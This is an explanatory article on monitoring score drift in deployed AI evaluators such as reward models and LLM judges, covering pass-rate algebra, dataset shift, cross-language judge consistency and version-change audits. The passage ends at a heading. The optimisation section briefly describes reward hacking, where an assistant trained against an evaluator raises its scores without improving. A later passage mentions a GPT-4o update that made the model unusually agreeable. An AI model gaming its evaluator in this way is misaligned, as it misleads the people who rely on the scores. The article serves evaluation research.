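# Monitoring Score Drift in Deployed AI Evaluators as Users and Products Change

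## What is a learned evaluator, and what can make its scores drift?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that assigns a score or a pass/fail verdict to a piece of work, such as a chatbot's reply, a code change or an essay. The work may come from another AI system or a person. Organisations use these evaluators because nobody can read everything a large product puts out. The scores feed dashboards and filters, and developers often train the next model on them.

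A deployed evaluator's scores usually change over time. For example, the share of work that passes may fall by several points over a summer. *Score drift* is any lasting change in the score distribution, meaning how often each score occurs over a stated set of items and a stated period. The term does not specify a cause, which has to be investigated separately. Different people may have started using the product, the work may have got worse, the evaluator may have changed, or the people whose judgement it imitates may have changed their minds. An evaluator can also become less accurate while its score distribution stays the same, which is harder to notice.

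### The evaluator and its vocabulary

A retailer might use an AI support assistant to answer customers' questions about refunds, late parcels and broken kettles, and a second model to pass or fail each answer.

That second model could be a *classifier*, which learns from answers that people have already marked good or bad and outputs the probability that a new answer is good. It could be a *reward model*, which developers usually fit to people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to train the assistant. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, separates scalar ones, which assign a number to a response, from generative ones, which write a critique. The retailer could also use a *judge*, a general-purpose language model that is given a description of a good answer and asked for a verdict. Or it could use a *critic*, whose written objections matter as well as its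 verdict. The best-known use of critics is code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as a way to monitor AI-written code, since there is too much of it for people to check thoroughly.

The names for these evaluators overlap, since *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model. For monitoring, how each kind can change matters more. A classifier changes when somebody retrains it, and a judge changes when somebody edits its prompt or the vendor updates the model behind it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that longer critiques tend to cover more of the real problems but are also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks. A critic that grows wordier will therefore probably fail more work, both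 good and bad.

Many evaluators produce a *score* and then use it to reach a verdict. Suppose the retailer's evaluator gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, and the retailer passes any answer that scores 0.5 or above. This cutoff is the *threshold*, and raising it fails more bad answers but also more good ones. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often answers are good, so that about 80% of the answers scoring around 0.8 are good. Scores that are calibrated for one mix of answers may not be for another.

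"In fact good" means good according to people. A *reference label* is the human judgement that the retailer checks the evaluator against. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats such labels as the truth and assumes that raters either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure. This is a convenient simplification. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), two people who rated the same batches of job interviews conducted by an AI agent differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

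An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of answers with stored reference labels, which the current evaluator rescores at intervals. Neither the answers nor the labels change, so a lasting shift in those scores suggests that the evaluator has changed. A *surface* is a place in the product where the evaluator is used, such as the retailer's chat window or email desk. A *slice* is any subset that the retailer analyses separately, such as Spanish-language refund questions in the chat window.

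### The pass rate

The number most likely to sit on the retailer's dashboard is the pass rate, p. It depends on three quantities: q, the share of answers that are good by the reference label; a, the share of good answers that the evaluator passes; and b, the *false-pass rate*, which is the share of bad answers that it passes. Good answers make up q of the stream and contribute q·a to the passes. Bad answers make up the remaining 1 − q and contribute (1 − q)·b. Hence:

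p = q·a + (1 − q)·b

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. In medical testing terms, a is the evaluator's sensitivity and 1 − b is its specificity.

Suppose 80% of the assistant's answers are good (q = 0.80), and the evaluator passes 95% of the good answers (a = 0.95) and 20% of the bad ones (b = 0.20). Out of 1,000 answers, the evaluator passes 760 of the 800 good ones and 40 of the 200 bad ones, so the pass rate is 0.80.

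The pass rate here equals the true share of good answers only because the 40 good answers that fail offset the 40 bad ones that pass. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect evaluator's pass rate equals the true share only when q = b/(1 − a + b), which here is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. The pass rate overstates quality below that value and understates it above. If q fell to 0.60, the dashboard would show 0.65.

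The equation also runs backwards. Written as p = b + (a − b)·q, it makes the pass rate a straight line in q with slope a − b, here 0.75, so a ten-point fall in quality shows up as a fall of 7.5 points. Solving for q gives

q = (p − b)/(a − b)

which is the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. It needs values for a and b, and these have to come from reference labels. It also needs a decent gap between them: *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.75, an error of 0.03 in the pass rate throws the estimate of q out by 0.04. With a gap of 0.15 the same error throws it out by 0.20.

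If a and b are equal, the pass rate contains no information about quality. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to this in an ordering agent for food-and-drink brands. The system's automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The system also had a judge, which attached a note about a suspected bug to 125 of the 220 conversations in a corpus, but nobody had connected its quality scores to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check, so a 100% pass rate was compatible with almost any level of quality.

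### Four causes

*Population shift* is a change in who uses the system or what they submit. Suppose the retailer starts selling heat pumps, and heat pump customers come to make up a fifth of the traffic. The assistant answers only half of their questions correctly. The evaluator has little to check technical claims against, so it passes 95% of the good answers to these questions but also 65% of the bad ones. Their pass rate is 0.475 + 0.325 = 0.80, the same as for the rest of the traffic, so the overall pass rate on the dashboard does not change, even though the number of bad answers that pass has risen from 40 to 97 per thousand answers.

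The *quality of the judged work* can change even when the customers and their questions stay the same. For example, the retailer might have moved the assistant to a cheaper model. If q falls to 0.70 and the evaluator's error rates don't change, the pass rate drops to 0.725.

*Evaluator change* is a change in the evaluator's weights, prompt, rubric or serving that causes the same answer to get a different score. A stricter evaluator with a = 0.875 and b = 0.125 would also bring the pass rate to 0.725, without any change in the answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. They add that the settings for generating text and the parser that extracts a verdict from it can also change the score of a fixed response. The retailer may not know that the evaluator has changed, because a vendor can alter the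 model it serves under a fixed name, as Zhang and Esposito point out about the models behind their interviewing agent.

*Standard change* is a change in what the raters or the policy count as good. Suppose the retailer cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the assistant or the evaluator. In every thousand answers, 100 that raters used to call good now promise the customer too much, but the evaluator still passes them. By the new standard, q falls to 0.70 and b rises to 0.47. The pass rate is still 0.80 because no score has changed. A standard change moves the scores only if somebody rewrites the rubric, which is also an evaluator change, or alters the assistant in response.

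| Situation | q | a | b | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Heat-pump buyers join (population shift) | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Assistant gets worse (quality of work) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| Evaluator gets stricter (evaluator change) | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.725 |
| Returns policy tightens (standard change) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

This example uses invented figures, but the problem it shows is real. Someone who watched only the pass rate could not see that the heat-pump launch or the new returns policy had changed anything, and could not tell whether a drop came from a worse assistant or a stricter evaluator. Several causes also often occur at once, since a product launch can bring new customers, a new prompt for the assistant and a revised rubric in the same week.

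### How the causes map onto dataset shift

Statisticians have older terms for differences between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. Here, an item is a customer's question together with the answer, and each item has a reference label. In *covariate shift*, the mix of items changes, but any given item keeps the same chance of each label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. In *label shift*, the share of each label changes, but the mix of items within each label stays the same. *Concept shift* usually means that the relation between items and labels changes.

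Population shift corresponds roughly to covariate shift, a change in the quality of the work to label shift, and standard change to concept shift. Evaluator change has no counterpart because the classification describes how X and Y vary together, and the evaluator is part of neither.

The other pairings are also approximate. New customers bring new questions, but they usually change the share of good answers too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes "pure" covariate shift, in which the label shares stay constant, from a "mixed" kind in which they change. Population shift may be closer to the sub-population shift listed in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change.

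Covariate shift causes a further problem for anyone who reads scores instead of answers. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that the covariate-shift property can break when a transformation of the items loses information. An evaluator's score is such a transformation, since it reduces a whole conversation to one number. In the heat-pump example, the evaluator and the standard stay the same, and every answer keeps the label it would always have had. Calibration still fails, because an answer that passes has a 95% chance of being good among the old customers and a 59% chance among the new ones.

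Label shift fits a change in the assistant only if its new mistakes resemble its old ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires a slightly weaker condition, that a and b stay constant while q changes. Lee and colleagues simulated this case, holding the true accuracy of the test data at 0.5 and varying that of the human-labelled sample from 0.25 to 0.75. Their corrected estimate stayed unbiased, unlike the four alternatives they compared. But the simulation assumes that a and b are constant, and a new model may well make smoother, more plausible errors that pass more often. Researchers sometimes have to assume constancy without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on pairs of review comments that involved AI reviewers, applied them to pairs from two human reviewers, and called this step a "plausible but untested assumption".

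The closest match is between standard change and concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any method that estimates the share of each label, and in 2023 it reported no known method of this type designed to counter it. The answers may look no different when the standard changes, so the retailer has to ask people again for new labels.

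### Two meanings of "judge drift"

Recent papers on language-model judges blur these distinctions by using "judge drift" for different things. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses it to mean that the judge itself changes, for example through a silent version update or an edit to its scoring prompt. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that a fixed judge loses agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. They name user behaviour, application policies and the mix of cases as possible sources. An earlier survey, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), grouped both under "evaluation drift", which it attributed to model updates or contextual changes.

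The heat-pump launch shows why the difference matters. The evaluator has not changed, so it would score an anchor set of old kettle and refund questions just as it did before, and there is no judge drift in Li's sense. But there is considerable drift in Kleinkop and colleagues' sense, because the share of verdicts that match the reference labels has fallen from 92% to about 87%. A team that had read one paper and bought a tool based on the other would misinterpret the tool's results.

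*Evaluator change* is therefore the better name for what Li describes, and *agreement loss* for the falling match with reference labels. An evaluator change need not cause agreement loss, since the new version may be better than the old. Agreement can also fall while the evaluator recognises good and bad answers as well as it did before. If the assistant's q falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and both error rates stay the same, overall agreement falls from 92% to 90.5%, because this evaluator errs more often on bad answers and there are now more of them.

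## How do new users, languages and products change the scores?

Suppose the retailer opens its chat window to Spanish-speaking customers. Nobody changes the evaluator, and its scores on the anchor set stay the same. It still passes 80% of the English answers but only 65% of the Spanish ones.

The assistant may be worse in Spanish. If the evaluator's error rates are the same in both languages (a = 0.95 and b = 0.20), a pass rate of 0.65 means that 60% of the Spanish answers are good. The difference in quality is real, and the retailer should fix the assistant. But the assistant may also be equally good in both languages, with 80% good answers in each. If the evaluator passes only 610 of every 800 good Spanish answers, and still passes 40 of every 200 bad ones, the pass rate is again 0.65. The evaluator's errors then cause the lower pass rate, and work on the assistant would be wasted. To tell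 the two cases apart, the retailer needs reference labels for some of the Spanish answers.

### Why an unchanged evaluator can misjudge new inputs

Some of what an evaluator learns from its training examples holds only for those examples. If most of the good answers were in formal standard English, it may treat formality as a sign of quality and mark down a correct answer in a regional dialect. Length can distort scores in the same way. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of language-model judges. The same information may therefore score lower where replies have to be short, such as in text messages.

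The evaluator may also lack context it used to have. On the email desk, for instance, it might see only the last message of a thread. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, Hallmen and André (2026) had small language models rate transcripts of students practising conversations with simulated patients and parents, and used those ratings to predict an expert's overall verdict. In one set of conversations, a microphone failure left both voices on one channel, so software had to work out who was speaking. Repairing the speaker labels raised the correlation with the experts' ratings in that set by 0.08 to 0.10.

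A rubric written for one task may not fit another. Hallmen and André used a judge's answers to predict expert ratings in a kind of conversation that was new to the predicting model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the expert ratings when the judge was asked about general qualities such as empathy and clarity, and 0.42 when it was asked about techniques from the experts' own rating forms, such as paraphrasing.

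The work being scored can also come from a new source. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) decided against comparing students with language models on the open questions in *LEXAM*, a benchmark of Swiss law-exam questions, partly because students write concise answers under time pressure and the models do not.

### Prompt shift and response shift

These changes can affect the questions, the answers or both. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, use the term *prompt shift* when the questions differ from those in the evaluator's training data. In *response shift*, the questions are the same kind as before but the answers come from a different source, such as a new model. If the retailer moved its assistant to a cheaper model, that would cause only response shift. Spanish-speaking customers cause both, because their questions are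 new and the assistant's answers to them are too.

A year earlier, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) had measured the two effects separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model that picks the better of two summaries of a text, and machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its choices that were right.

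| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the texts lowered the reward model's accuracy by two points, while translating the summaries lowered it by almost seven. The model was probably scoring the summaries largely on their own, since accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected even when they replaced the texts with random words. Its apparent robustness to prompt shift may therefore be a weakness, because an evaluator that makes little use of the question will fail to catch a fluent answer to a different question.

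They also inserted, deleted or replaced random words to damage the text to varying degrees. When the summaries were lightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When the damage was heavy, confidence fell as well, and the model ended up better calibrated than on clean text. The results for translations were similar to those for lightly damaged text. Low confidence may therefore help identify garbled text, but it is less likely to help identify well-written text in another language, such as Spanish.

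This result comes from one reward model and one summarisation dataset. The labels came from people who had read the English originals, so some of the apparent errors may be cases where a clumsy translation made the better summary worse than the other one.

Lin and colleagues then compared explicit reward models, which developers train to score answers, with implicit ones. An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate evaluator. Its scores come from the probabilities that the trained assistant gives to each answer. On data like the training data, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, both lost accuracy, but the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, a difference that testing only on familiar data would not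 have shown. The implicit models trailed by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

To isolate prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To isolate response shift, they kept the prompts and had a different model write the answers. The explicit models did better in both tests. But the reference labels for the new answers came from GPT-4, not people, so the second test measured agreement with another evaluator.

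Accuracy in these studies means picking the better of two answers to the same question. A dashboard usually shows something else, the average score over many questions, and that average can move even when the evaluator ranks every pair correctly. The reason lies in how developers usually train reward models. For a question x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the training depends only on the difference

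r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

where r is the score. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question leaves all the differences unchanged, so the model fits the training data exactly as well as before. The data therefore do not settle whether answers about heat pumps should score around 2 or around 7. If customers ask about heat pumps more often, the average score may rise or fall for no reason connected with quality.

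*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model trained on helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then plotted each answer's score against its rank among the 100. The paper defines calibration by rank rather than by the chance that an answer is good, so in a calibrated model an answer scoring 0.7 would beat 70% of the other answers to the same prompt. For most prompts the scores were far from this, by amounts that varied with the prompt. Ten prompts are too few to show how common the problem is, but they do show that the same score can mean different things for different prompts. Replacing scores with ranks removes the inconsistency, but the model that wrote the answers then averages 0.5 on every prompt, including those it answers badly.

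A judge may also favour answers from a new model in its own family. Fan and colleagues report such a bias in two of their judges, but their figures show how hard it is to isolate. On a 100-point scale, Qwen3-32B gave its own exam answers 56.7, while GPT-4o gave them 45.6. At least some of that 11-point gap may reflect a general leniency towards weaker answers, because Qwen3-32B also scored GPT-OSS-20B's answers 16 points higher than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI.

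### Judges across languages

More recent studies have mostly looked at prompted judges, and many did not check the judge in the languages where they used it. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings (those with languages that have little labelled data). Twenty-three compared the judge with human or gold-standard labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against human ratings only in English.

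Fu and Liu (2025) tested judges in 25 languages and found an average consistency of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. The retailer should therefore be as suspicious when Spanish answers pass more often than English ones as when they pass less often.

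Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges give the same verdict when the language changes. They started with 356 English question-and-answer pairs, 300 about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance and 56 about violence and other overt harms. They used Google Translate to translate the pairs into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether the answer was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave warnings. The researchers also made ten English paraphrases of each regulated-advice answer.

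The table shows results for the safety criterion. The first figure in each cell is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The figure in brackets is the percentage of matching verdicts.

| Judge | Regulated advice, six languages | Overt harm, six languages | Regulated advice, English paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) | 0.34 (78%) |
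| GPT-4o-Mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) | 0.13 (99%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) | 0.65 (85%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) | 0.08 (98%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) | 0.49 (98%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) | 0.63 (98%) |

The two figures can differ widely because most verdicts were the same. If two judges each call a random 98% of answers safe, they will still agree about 96% of the time. Command-A's 99% on regulated advice is therefore almost no evidence of consistency. GPT-4o-Mini called every regulated-advice answer safe in every language, so its verdicts were perfectly stable but gave no information about the answers.

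When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six judges with each other, the subject affected agreement more than the language did. On English answers, alpha for safety was 0.60 for overt harm and −0.04 for regulated advice. For overt harm in Telugu, the language with the lowest agreement of the six, it was 0.42. The judges seem to have applied different definitions of "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated most of the regulated-advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

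Rewording an answer could affect scores as much as translating it. All six judges were less consistent across English paraphrases than across languages when judging whether an answer explained itself. This is not necessarily a fault, because some paraphrases deliberately compressed the answer or left the evaluation implicit, and a shortened answer may explain less. A translation can lose something too. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency and could not show which verdict was right. A few cases are still clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but safe in English, where the warning was also missing. The team's reading suggests that the English verdict was the mistake.

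Scores can also be inconsistent across dialects of one language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work that found this when judges identified toxic content. A filter that flags messages in one dialect twice as often as messages in another is not necessarily wrong. A better measure of its error is how often it flags messages that raters who know the dialect consider harmless.

Fan and colleagues found that language had little effect on how closely judges agreed with people. Three Swiss legal experts scored 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Of these, 37 answered German questions and 13 answered English ones. The correlation between each judge's scores and the experts' average scores was as follows.

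| Judge | English (13 items) | German (37 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.84 |

They also tested whether language explained the gap between a judge's score and the experts' score. Language accounted for 1% to 7% of the variation, and none of the four effects was statistically significant. For comparison, the experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with one another.

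The result is encouraging, but 13 English items are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.76 to 0.98 in English and from 0.58 to 0.87 in German. Correlation alone is also not enough, because it measures only whether a judge ranks answers as the experts do. A judge could rank perfectly in both languages and still be half a point harsher in one of them, which is a difference in *severity*. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, has the closest pair of correlations among the four judges, but language explained more of its score gap than of any other judge's (p = 0.066).

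The judges also had an easier task than those in the safety study, because they had a professor's model answer to compare with and worked in two languages that are well represented in training data. The result can't be assumed to hold for Telugu, or for an evaluator that has no model answer.

The benchmark's multiple-choice questions also help show whether a difference in scores is real, because they can be marked without a judge. Language models scored lower on the German open questions than on the English ones, and they also did worse on the German multiple-choice questions. With four options, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% right in English and 65% in German. So the judges probably did not cause the gap on the open questions. The German questions may have been harder, since they came from different exams.

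### A new subject in the same language

Hallmen and André varied the topic but kept the language fixed, using 195 German conversations: 57 medical consultations about a tick bite, 53 about vaccinating a baby, and 85 between a teacher and a parent. They trained a model on the judges' ratings and some nonverbal cues from two of the sets, then used it to predict the experts' ratings in the third. The average correlation was 0.53. Training within the third set gave only 0.42, and the gap remained when both methods had the same number of training conversations.

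Hallmen and André found that the order of scores carries over from one subject to another, but their result leaves open whether the levels do. They measured only whether the predictions put the conversations within each set in the right order, and they had to adjust the scores first because a judge's "3" marks a different level of quality in a clinic than in a parent–teacher meeting. The retailer's evaluator might therefore sort heat-pump answers from better to worse quite well and still have its threshold of 0.5 in the wrong place.

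### Essay scores by country and first language

Test providers have compared machine and human scores group by group for much longer. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared them by gender, ethnicity and country. Before a major revision of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, human raters and a scoring engine gave notably different average scores to essays from some demographic groups. The engine was used only to check the human score, with a limit on how far the two could differ, which protected candidates' results.

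*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes how Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to score essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They used 880 essays, 220 each by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model scored all four groups more leniently than the human raters did, and the German speakers most leniently. It met the test provider's reliability thresholds only for the Spanish speakers. Some combinations of first language and proficiency level had as few as four essays, so comparisons between those combinations are uncertain.

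A simple comparison of average machine scores would not have shown this. The groups in that collection of essays differ in their actual English, so an accurate evaluator *should* give them different averages. If M is a group's average machine score and H its average human score, the gap between groups A and B splits into two parts:

M_A − M_B = (H_A − H_B) + [(M_A − H_A) − (M_B − H_B)]

Suppose the evaluator's average scores are 4.0 for group A and 3.2 for group B, while the human averages are 3.7 and 3.1. The evaluator's gap is 0.8 and the human gap is 0.6, so the remaining 0.2 comes from the evaluator being more lenient to group A than to group B. The evaluator can also miss a real difference between two groups and give them equal averages.

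Even the 0.2 does not prove that the machine is wrong, since human raters have their own biases and may not know a writer's dialect. A third measure that depends on neither the raters nor the machine helps. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) compared both kinds of score with college grades. On a 90-minute task, the correlation with grades was 0.36 for hand scores and 0.34 for machine scores, so neither was clearly the better guide to grades.

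The same study found that machine scoring was more likely to narrow the gaps between racial and ethnic groups than to widen them. This doesn't necessarily show that the scoring is fair, because an evaluator that misses much of what distinguishes good work from bad tends to score everything close to the average, which also narrows gaps. If human raters give two equally large groups averages of 3 and 4, an evaluator that moves every score halfway to the overall average gives them 3.25 and 3.75. This halves the gap, but it also lowers the scores of the best writers in both groups.

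Agreement with human raters can also change because the raters changed. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested scoring models on French certification essays and then on a second collection of essays. The models did slightly better on the second collection, while individual human raters did worse. The paper's explanation is that many more raters contributed to the second set of scores. Each rater typically supplied half of the final score in the first set, and so was partly compared with their own rating, but supplied at most a tenth in the second. The human figures for the two collections are therefore not directly comparable.

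### Optimising against the evaluator

New inputs can also come from the developer, who creates them by using the evaluator to improve the assistant. The simplest method is *best-of-N*, in which the assistant drafts N answers and the customer gets the one with the highest score. The chance that the evaluator would rank this answer in the top tenth of all the answers the assistant might give is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 32.

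Selecting the top tenth of answers by score favours both good answers and ones that the evaluator overrates. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point is error. So even if the evaluator's scores are right on average across all answers, they are too high on average for the ones that customers see.

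Training the assistant on the scores shifts responses further, because the assistant can learn to write answers it would hardly ever have produced before. Lin and colleagues explain that the reward model has learned from a fixed set of human preferences, and the answers move away from that set as training continues. Here, using the evaluator causes the response shift. Scores can keep rising after quality has stopped improving, which researchers call *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from its original behaviour, which slows the process but does not correct the evaluator's errors.

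How well an evaluator scores unfamiliar answers can affect the assistant trained with it. Lin and colleagues trained a small model for two rounds with an explicit reward model, did the same with an implicit one, and compared the answers from each with GPT-4's. The model trained with the explicit reward model won 13.9% of its comparisons, and the one trained with the implicit reward model won 11.1%.

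A higher score from the evaluator used in training is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Balashankar and colleagues used a separate, larger model to judge their results. It agreed with human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time on their three tasks. It also belonged to the same model family as the reward model, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

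## What happens when the evaluator itself is updated?

Suppose a vendor retires the model behind the retailer's judge, and the retailer switches to its successor. The switch replaces the judge's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. An evaluator can also change when its prompt is rewritten or when there is a change in *serving*, meaning the hardware, software and settings that run the model.

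The retailer knows when it edits its own prompt, but changes to weights and serving are harder to notice because the vendor usually controls both. Even a short prompt edit can amount to a new scoring policy. To simulate a silent policy change, Li kept the same model and 0-to-4 scale but told the judge to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when unsure.

### What a model name refers to

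Most companies use an evaluator by sending requests over the internet to a named model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name refers to a service with many parts, including weights, system prompts, misuse filters and serving software. The vendor can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

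Third-party hosts add more uncertainty. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that a host may serve an older version of the model, a cheaper substitute or a *quantised* copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. A fault may also affect only some requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service. If 16% of the retailer's requests were misrouted and had a pass rate 20 points lower than the rest, its overall pass rate would fall by only about three points.

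A dated model name reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its responses as a clue to the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 of these fingerprints, collected over two months from six model names. None of the names, including the dated ones, identified a single configuration.

A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean new behaviour, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored the output of 189 hosted endpoints. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks (2.2 per endpoint per year) and 11 across 71 endpoints at another host, Chutes (0.8 per endpoint per year). The method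 can detect a single step of further training, so some of these changes were probably too small to affect a judge's scores. It also needs the provider to return the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, did so.

### Five version changes in an essay audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how far scores move when one version of a judge replaces another. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The study used 12 judges and 2,377 essays, of which 1,400 were in English and 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Eleven judges scored every essay three times, and the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, did so only for the Portuguese ones.

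The table shows the five version changes on the Portuguese essays. Agreement with the human scores is quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Change in agreement (90% interval) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
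| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would plausibly produce. If a school had scored one group of essays with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good group with Sonnet 4.6, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse, or 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human scores.

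The data refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity moves while agreement stays within 0.02 of its old value. Four of the five intervals for the change in agreement exclude zero, and none fits inside that margin, although the Opus interval misses by only 0.001.

This is probably because this kind of kappa falls when a judge's scores are well above or below the human ones. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 points below the human scores and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, so agreement fell. The older Llama model averaged 30 points above and the newer one 40 below, about the same distance, and agreement did not clearly change. Such offsets don't affect correlation, so a team that tracked only correlation would have seen almost no change. Correlation never moved by more than 0.03, and it rose slightly when Sonnet's average fell by 133 points.

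Comparing the two versions on the same essays is a more direct test. If d is the new score minus the old score for one essay, and d has a standard deviation of s across m essays, the standard error of the average shift is

s/√m

With s = 50, the standard error is about 11 points for 20 essays and 5 points for 100. With 20 essays, a 133-point shift is obvious but a 19-point shift is easy to miss. Sunkavalli tested this by repeatedly drawing small sets of essays from the collected scores. With 20 essays, the paired check caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4% to 6%. Detecting the Opus change took about 100 essays. This analysis was not pre-registered.

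The paired check needs no human labels, but it can't show which version is right. It also can't show whether a difference came from the model's weights or from how the model was served, because all the judges ran on one hosting platform and either could have changed between versions.

### Origin, order and resolution

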